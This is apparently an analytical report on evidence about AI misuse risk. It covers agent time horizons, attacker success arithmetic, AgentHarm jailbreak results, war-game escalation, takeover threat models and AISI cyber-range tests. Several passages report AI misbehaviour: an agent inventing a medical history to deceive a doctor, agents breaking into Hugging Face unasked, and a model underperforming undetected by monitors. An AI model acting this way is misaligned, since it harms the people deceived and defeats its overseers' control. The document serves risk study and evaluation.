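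The retry formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is often false for AI agents. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

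Suppose a model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at another third, and succeeds half the time at the rest. Its average chance of success on one attempt is then 50%. A second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 58%, rather than the 75% expected if attempts were independent. No number of attempts would raise it above 67%, because a third of the tasks are beyond the model.

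This pattern is common in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying the same plan against the same target therefore helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. Trying a different target helps more, because the obstacle that stopped the agent may not exist there. It also helps more to have an operator who sees where the agent is stuck and gets it past that point.

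### Time horizons and the half-life model

Researchers rarely know how many steps a real plan has, so they often measure its length in human working time. METR has skilled people attempt its tasks and generally takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, P(t) is the agent's predicted success rate and β sets how steeply that rate falls as t increases. The number h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. An 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

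A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people whose times METR uses to measure difficulty have little background on each task, like a newly hired contractor, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of surviving a task of length t is then

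P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the success rate.

This is the chain calculation in another form. If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step is equally likely to succeed, then each added step lowers the chance of finishing by the same proportion. At 95% per step, that chance falls to about half after 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it takes 69 steps.

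Ord's model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when a user needs more reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, roughly fitted this prediction, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the half-life model. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. At that task length, the half-life model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, compared with 20% on METR's fitted curve.

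Ord has since changed his mind and, in a February 2026 post titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the half-life model. The chance of failure per minute (the *hazard*) is constant when k is 1, but falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. In that case, an agent that survives the early part is less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

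Setting k to 0.6 lowers the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 to about 44 minutes, which is still well above 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have a lower k, closer to that of humans, which would explain the gap. But Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was about the same as for other agents, and Ord said this puzzled him.

Some of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. METR (2026) explains that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and that these failures make the fitted curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

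A falling curve of this kind also can't show that the hazard declines *within* a task. If an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and thirty minutes on the other half, the hazard is constant on every task. But the easy tasks make up more of the successes as length increases, so the combined curve flattens. Its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of a fifth instead of a third. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

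Zhao proves the general point and then looks at repeated runs of the same task, which can separate the two explanations under certain assumptions. He finds no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence suggests that hazards rise, as they would if errors compounded. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. None of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise on tasks that people had completed while being timed. I have little confidence in either direction, because the data don't yet settle the question.

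The choice of model makes a large difference when estimating the danger of a long plan. At four times an agent's 50% horizon, the half-life model gives a success rate of 6%, while a curve with k at 0.6 gives 20%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. Under the half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the longer tasks should have had a rate of only 21%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the longer tasks may be different in kind, but the half-life model looks too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones.

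The two errors matter to different attackers. An attacker who gets one chance needs high reliability, which agents have only on tasks far shorter than their 50% horizon. Nobody knows exactly how much shorter. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold.

An attacker who can fail without being detected may need only a 5% chance of success per attempt. In the half-life model, the chance of success falls to 5% for plans about four times as long as the 50% horizon. On a curve with k at 0.6, it falls to 5% at about eleven times that horizon. If each failure had a 5% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker would have even odds of eventually succeeding at plans of these lengths. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

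### What METR has measured recently

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. As of March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. On METR's private tasks, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the difference mostly to a handful of public tasks on which the model did very well, apparently legitimately.

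METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at only 1 hour 16 minutes after a rough correction for errors in the human times. The same correction lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. Even without such corrections, the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because there are few long tasks.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Several later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon yet. Cheating makes the longest measurements even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate.

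METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

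The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for these systems as tasks that take thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

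Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks supports him, since months earlier some models already had 50% horizons of many hours on METR's tasks. His objection also applies, at least partly, to attacks. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a real attack, defenders respond, and the attacker may need to persuade people or handle objects. I think a horizon is a rough guide to the software parts of a harmful plan and is almost no use for predicting the rest.

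### Attempts, success and harm

Expected harm has three factors: the number of attempts, the chance of success, and the average harm per success. Different kinds of help from AI raise different factors.

AI advice mainly raises the chance of success by filling in steps that a person doesn't know. It may also raise the number of attempts if people who would have given up come to believe they could succeed. An AI agent that carries out orders can raise the number of attempts directly, because the same people can run more campaigns. Help with choosing targets or widening an attack raises the harm per success.

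An agent can increase expected harm even if it is worse at the job than the people it replaces. Suppose a gang runs 10 extortion campaigns a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If agents let the gang run 100 campaigns a year but only 5% succeed, the expected harm rises to $10 million a year.

Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises the number of attempts and, for less skilled attackers, the chance of success, while the harm per success stays fixed. They acknowledge that if agents became fully autonomous, the number of attacks might depend on the agents' abilities rather than on how many people want to attack. In their illustrative estimate, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion in annual harm, about 73% of it from low-skill attacks such as phishing. They also leave out AI's help to defenders,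 whom they judge best equipped against those low-skill attacks. Defensive tools could both lower p and raise d.

If each campaign includes several attempts, the formula has to use the eventual success rate, p/(p + (1 − p)d), and the number of campaigns. Using the eventual rate with the number of attempts would count the retries twice.

Finally, the expected number of disasters doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If all 100 rely on the same model and fail at the same step, the chance of any disaster may be close to 1%, but if one group succeeds, all of them might. The expected number is one in both cases. Groups that share a model are closer to the second case, and a single new release that could do the missing step would raise the odds for all of them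 at once.

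## Systems given dangerous controls and told to use them

If an operator has already connected an AI system to dangerous machinery, causing harm may take only a single command. The outcome then depends on whether the system will issue the command when told to, and whether the command works. Early public tests of dangerous AI did not separate these two questions, so people could confuse a system's refusal to cause harm with an inability to do so.

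### Two tests from 2023

In the spring of 2023 an unknown person set up ChaosGPT with AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop so they could pursue a goal without further prompting. According to The Jerusalem Post, the operator described the agent as destructive, power-hungry and manipulative. It had five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality, and was set to run until it achieved them. The result was web searches and Twitter posts, which suggested an interest in the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever built. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent or a person was writing the posts.

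ChaosGPT failed because a search engine and a social media account were not enough to obtain a nuclear weapon, and because the models of the time were bad at planning, not because its underlying model refused to continue. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what the same system would have done if it had controlled a valve or a switch.

Later that year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng ran nearly the opposite test. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) reports that he gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war, then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are their biggest cause. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change instead.

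Success would have taken only one function call, so the result depended almost entirely on GPT-4's willingness, not its skill. Ng tested whether it would start a nuclear war as a means to a harmless goal. He never ordered it to start one, and a model that passes his test might still obey such an order. A function labelled as the start of a nuclear war is also an obvious trap. A real control might have a dull name like "valve 14", and a model could operate it without being told what it affects.

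The number of attempts matters too. If something never happens in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ng doesn't say how many times he tried. If he tried 50 times, the true rate could still be about 6%, which would be an unacceptable risk of nuclear war each time someone asks for help with emissions. Ng may be right that the chance of an AI wiping out humanity by accident in this way seems "vanishingly small", but his experiment can't establish a rate that low.

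### What a takeover would have required

ChaosGPT's goals included global dominance. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, examined how far the language models of that period were from being able to achieve it. A takeover catastrophe in his sense is far worse than anything the state laws require: AI systems control the world, people can't shut them down, and the result is disastrous. He wrote the risk as

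R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the chance that the systems could take over and P_K is the chance that catastrophe follows if they could. P_T depends on six abilities, which Baum drew mainly from earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: increasing their own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. P_K depends on a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals.

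Baum found some sign of all six abilities but large gaps in most of them. The clearest gap was in strategising. In one experiment he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order, and it offered "Survive to both need we". Only manipulation and economic productivity looked promising, and even those were limited by the models' tendency to invent facts. In hacking and research, people used the models as tools, and Baum thought the models would need further abilities to run such operations themselves. He judged the chance that the models of 2024 could take over to be low, perhaps very low.

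He declined to call it zero because testers might have missed some abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a model might hide what it can do.

Parts of this assessment are now out of date. OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that much of the gap Baum saw in hacking has closed. His third reason has also become less theoretical. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, it did so without its monitors detecting it.

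AI has advanced less in self-improvement. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Baum advised governments to watch the seven characteristics and act more aggressively if warning signs appeared. A warning sign has appeared for at least one of them, hacking.

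### Direct orders, with tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models both harmful orders and simulated tools for carrying them out, which neither 2023 test had done. It was larger than those tests, though it covered lesser harms than nuclear war. It had 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task had four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. The simulated email function, for instance, returned a plausible reply but sent nothing.

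Every task also had a harmless version on the same topic, which showed how well a model could do such work when it had no reason to refuse. The researchers scored the models using checklists that gave partial credit, for example for using the right tools in the right order. They ran each model twice on the harmful tasks, once with a plain request and once with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse.

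| Model | Refused, plain request | Score, plain request | Refused, jailbreak | Score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |

Mistral's model hardly needed a jailbreak to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not in the table, refused most often, at 88.3%. The models' ranking on plain requests mostly reflected how willing they were to comply, so someone who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was bad at carrying out tasks.

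Jailbroken models remained competent on these tasks, although people had hoped that jailbreaking would impair them. With the jailbreak, GPT-4o accepted 86.4% of the tasks and scored 84.2% on those it accepted. Its overall score was the product of the two, 72.7%. It scored 89.9% on the harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak reduced its competence a little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's competence barely changed, at 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 82% on the harmless ones.

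Instructions from the operator also made a large difference. Adding a short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate for plain requests from 48.9% to 82.6%. This helps a company that is worried about customers misusing its service, but it gives no protection against an operator with harmful aims, who would leave the instruction out.

The AgentHarm tasks were easy, typically requiring three or four function calls, and Andriushchenko and colleagues call them proxies that do not amount to dangerous abilities in themselves. AgentHarm is good evidence about models' obedience and basic competence in 2024, but it does not show whether those models could have finished anything catastrophic.

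### Harmful agent tasks in 2026

Newer tests use real software. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on the same 50 harmful tasks, using physical phones and commercial apps. The tasks were given in plain language, without a jailbreak. A person had to approve every action before it took effect and blocked final steps that would have done harm, such as sending an abusive message.

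GPT-5.4 refused 76% of the tasks and completed 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 14% and completed the other 86%. AutoGLM-Phone, an open-source model built for operating phones, refused none and had the highest completion rate, 96%, although it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Another small model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, completed 78% and averaged 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person.

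A model can recognise that an instruction is harmful without refusing it. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl-1.5-8B only to judge whether instructions were harmful, it flagged 68.8% of them, but it refused none when given the same instructions as tasks. The commercial models were better at refusing open abuse than fraud, which looks like ordinary messaging on a phone screen.

These rates need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues define misuse as anything whose result would break one of six laws and regulations on the use of apps, and their categories include posts that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage. Many countries would treat these posts as ordinary speech, and an agent's willingness to help with them is weak evidence of whether it would help with a massacre.

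An operator can also hide a harmful aim by splitting it into steps that each look legitimate but are harmful in combination. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks built this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, complied with 73.63% of them when it ran Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model. The figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own models, but it shows that a well-known program gives little protection by itself when the operator can choose the model it runs.

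The developers' own tests don't show a steady trend. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when agents received harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or planning violence. According to a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI observed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened with the next release, and it responded by adjusting what the models refuse.

Anthropic reports in its summary of Claude Sonnet 5's tests that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also turned down more harmless ones. Opus 5.5, tested without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, helped with legitimate and borderline security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. A developer can make a model more or less willing to help without changing what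 it is able to do, and erring in either direction has drawbacks.

Safeguards on weapons questions now look fairly strong against a single jailbreak attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These tests measure how models answer requests for help, not what they do as agents.

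If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once after 12 tries on the Google model and after 50 on OpenAI's. In practice, a failed jailbreak tends to fail again, and an account that sends dozens of them may get banned. Account checks can therefore protect as much as raising the refusal rate by a few percentage points.

### When one command is enough

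An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps will rarely finish a 32-step plan, but if someone connects it to a dangerous control so that only one step remains, it will succeed 90% of the time.

Beyond that point, extra skill makes very little difference. Suppose a strong model obeys a quarter of harmful orders and carries out a one-step order correctly 99% of the time, while a weak model obeys every order and carries it out correctly 90% of the time. The strong model causes the harm about 25% of the time and the weak one 90%. An operator who can choose between them will use the weak one, so the best models' refusals protect a direct control only if the operator can't switch to a weaker, more obedient model.

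A sceptic might object that AI is irrelevant here, and this is largely correct. Anyone who can connect a model to a floodgate can already open the floodgate, and a ten-line program with no intelligence could open it too. Uplift is what a model adds to what an operator could already achieve, and in this case it is almost zero.

Giving an AI system a dangerous control adds risk when using that control previously required several people. For example, a dangerous release at a chemical plant might require four engineers, each at a separate console and each able to refuse. If the plant replaces them with an agent that holds all four accounts, the person who instructs the agent no longer needs anybody's agreement, even if the agent isn't clever. The plant has replaced four possible refusals with one, which depends on which model it bought and who writes the model's instructions. How often people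 would give or refuse such an order is a separate question, but this loss of possible refusals is the main reason to worry about giving dangerous controls to systems with modest capabilities.

### War games

In the most extreme case, a model controls a state. Researchers have simulated this, usually without ordering the model to attack anyone. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight agents running the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The agents chose from actions that ranged from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear strike.

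Five models each played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic model.

In the 2026 study *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much less common. No model surrendered in any of the games.

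These results seem to contradict Ng's, since his GPT-4 never called the nuclear function. The difference is probably in the framing. Ng's model was an assistant given a climate problem, and its training strongly discouraged mass killing, whereas a model playing a fictional head of state is in a game where a nuclear strike is a legal move. A model's willingness to cause harm in one framing is a poor predictor of its willingness in another.

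The main objection to the war games is likewise that a choice in a simulation may not predict a choice in a real crisis. Nothing is at stake for the models, their training text includes many thrillers and strategy games in which crises escalate, and a game designed to study escalation offers plenty of opportunities for it. Human players also do things in games that they would never do in office. The 95% figure describes Payne's games, not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

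But this objection is limited, because a model in a real war room would also receive the crisis as text and might have no reliable way to tell it from an exercise. Its habits from exercises could carry over to a real crisis for that reason alone.

Companies are already selling language models for such work. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama model for American military planners, and how Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies. These arrangements don't put a model in charge of a weapon, but they do make the models' advice a practical concern. The war games provide some of the little evidence about what that advice might be under pressure.

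### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have mostly rejected letting AI decide on nuclear use. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and again in its 2024 planning guidance, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged in 2022 to maintain human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions on nuclear use.

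Erskine and Miller see an international consensus here, which seems fair as far as the principle goes. But the commitments are political statements, and no outside inspector can check what software a nuclear command system runs. Russia, which has the largest arsenal, has not joined any of the statements above. A broader, non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul, supported by 61 states, also calls for human control over nuclear decisions.

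The 2026 talks between the United States and China do not appear to have changed this. Axios reported that in September the two governments agreed to a dialogue about advanced AI, and the American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both could help in a crisis, for instance if one side needed to explain that an AI agent had acted without orders, but neither limits how a nuclear power may use AI. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi still appears to be more specific about nuclear weapons than the 2026 agreement.

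A promise to keep a human in the loop also permits extensive use of AI. Erskine and Miller distinguish a system that makes the decision from one that supplies an input, *or even the input*, to the person who makes it. A president who has minutes to respond to a machine's assessment that missiles are on the way is formally in the loop. But people tend to defer to computer output (automation bias), and time pressure leaves little chance to question it. A human veto is most useful when the human has an independent source of information.

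Erskine and Miller also point out that, outside the nuclear field, international talks on military AI have concentrated on weapons in battle and have rarely considered AI that informs the decision to go to war. Automated responses to cyberattacks, or encounters between drones, could start a conflict before any leader has decided to fight.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from cases like these that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone doesn't confer it. Humans are no more intelligent than they were thousands of years ago, but their tools and institutions have made them vastly more powerful. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people let it do.

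Safety work should therefore concentrate on permissions. An operator can give each system only the access its task needs, keep logs, require human approval for irreversible acts and install physical limits that no command can override. Operators can do all of this without solving the harder problem of making a model's goals reliably good. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend autonomy slowly, because customers, courts and regulators punish those that hand control to unreliable machines.

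The argument fits most of the evidence above. ChaosGPT had a terrible goal but no power to achieve it, while the phone agents in Sun and colleagues' study needed little more than an ordinary user's account to do real harm.

The best reply is that a skilled system can obtain access that nobody granted it. Two of the six abilities on Baum's list, manipulation and hacking, are ways of doing this. In the run that gave Sun and colleagues' paper its title, the operator gave a phone to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent invented a medical history and persuaded an online doctor, the one person whose job was to check, to write a prescription. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face went further, because nobody had asked the agents to break in.

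So the access term in the risk formula includes both the access people grant and the access the system can get for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that in every such case the system got past a weak check, and that they recommend stronger ones. A doctor who insists on seeing medical records, for example, is harder to fool. But this answer becomes less reassuring as models get better at finding flaws nobody knows about, because permission systems are themselves software, and administrators can't block access through flaws they don't know about.

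People also give more permissions to more capable systems. Baum describes a gradual takeover in which people keep handing over more of the economy and its infrastructure because the systems do the work well, until removing them would cause a collapse. No system breaks in anywhere in this scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that somebody has to grant each of those permissions, but a company has much more reason to give control of a floodgate to a system that can tell a drought from a storm than to one that can't.

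## Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone

A model that nobody has connected to a dangerous control may still be able to hack its way to one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how far advanced models can get by themselves in *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete.

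### What the agent has to do

The agent starts with a foothold inside the network. A real intruder would first have to break in, but Anterola and colleagues explain that every agent on the range starts with the same access so that the results are comparable. The agent then has to reach a protected internal database and steal sensitive data from it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function.

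The model is given a basic set-up of Kali Linux, a standard collection of security-testing tools, and some extra software. A complete attack requires all 32 steps, but AISI also counts how many steps each attempt completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take humans 20 hours.

The network has no active defenders and lacks security software that many companies have. The agent also faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so d, the chance in the retry formula that a failed attempt ends the campaign, is effectively zero on this range. An agent can keep making mistakes for hours, whereas a real security team might have locked it out after ten minutes. AISI therefore takes success on the range to show that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. Anterola and colleagues call the range the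 best available public proxy for autonomous attack ability, but they don't treat it as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

### Results from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model and for GPT-5.5. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* reported results for the newest OpenAI models on a different and harder range, a well-defended corporate network.

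The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. Budgets are in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

| Range | Model | Attempts and budget | Average steps | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 each, to 10 million tokens | Under 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
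| The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5; Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | Under 16 | 0 | 0–52% at the full budget |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | Under 16 | 0 | 0–52% at the full budget |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.4 | 10, to 100 million | Under 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10, to 100 million | 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
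| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10, to 100 million | 22 | 3 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10, to 100 million | – | 2, later 3 | 3–56%, later 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10, to 100 million | – | 6 | 26–88% |
| Hardened network | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0 | – |
| Hardened network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 | – | 11 | 72–100% |
| Hardened network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | – | 12 | 74–100% |

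An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The "under 16" entries follow from AISI's statement in its first Mythos report that Opus 4.6 was the next best model after Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.5 has two published scores. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's original figure of 2 completions in 10, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. AISI attributes the improved Mythos score to a newer version of the model but does not explain the change in GPT-5.5's. The later figure is the natural one to use, though the choice matters little because their confidence intervals are almost the same.

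AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't finish it, and neither could GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to measure how often it works. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. So Opus 4.6's failure in all ten attempts doesn't, by itself, rule out a success rate that would interest an attacker who can keep trying.

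The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on The Last Ones and the older version three times, but these scores alone don't establish that the newer one is better. If both had the same true success rate, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version probably is better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one could not. The difference between models is clear on the hardened network, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

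The average number of steps completed helps separate near misses from attempts that fell far short. If the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and three of those attempts reached 32, the other seven averaged about 18, barely further than Opus 4.6 got. The range may therefore have a hard stretch near the middle, and the main advantage of Mythos Preview may have been that it sometimes got past that stretch.

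The confidence intervals cover only random variation between attempts on the same network. Another company's network would have different flaws, so a model that always fails on The Last Ones might succeed there, and one that succeeds on The Last Ones might fail. Only testing on more ranges can reduce this uncertainty about other networks.

### How results rise with the computing budget

A model can keep working on an attack as long as someone pays for the computing. AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens, and it expects Mythos Preview to improve further with more. AISI also reported in a May 2026 post that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. A test that stops early can therefore understate how far a strong new model is ahead of its predecessors.

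AISI's narrower tests show how a token limit can make a model seem less capable than it is. These are self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a single program, and AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each so that it can compare results over the years. Six of the tasks take human experts an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time under the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

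The cost is modest. At the prices Infobae lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 million tokens would cost $800 if all were input and $4,000 if all were output, and discounts for reused text would lower the total. The public version of that model refuses many such tasks, so these figures indicate only the scale of the cost. An operator can provide computing time without knowing anything about hacking.

### The evidence behind OpenAI's Critical finding

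OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is based on automated tests, trials that OpenAI's experts supervised, and outside testing by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI published most of the scores below in the model's system card. The blogger Simon Willison gives the percentages for ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits | 78.5% | 100% |
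| ExploitGym | Use known flaws to run unauthorised code, in 869 challenges | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components similar to some in OpenAI's own systems | 1 solved | 10 solved |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
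| CyScenarioBench | Complete 10 long attack scenarios | 27% of attempts | 59% of attempts |

These percentages measure different things. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs code of its choice on the target in any of five attempts, and partial credit for partial progress. The SRE-Bench figure is the best of four attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The number of scenarios solved matters more than the average if an attacker can retry without being detected, but less if the attacker has only one chance.

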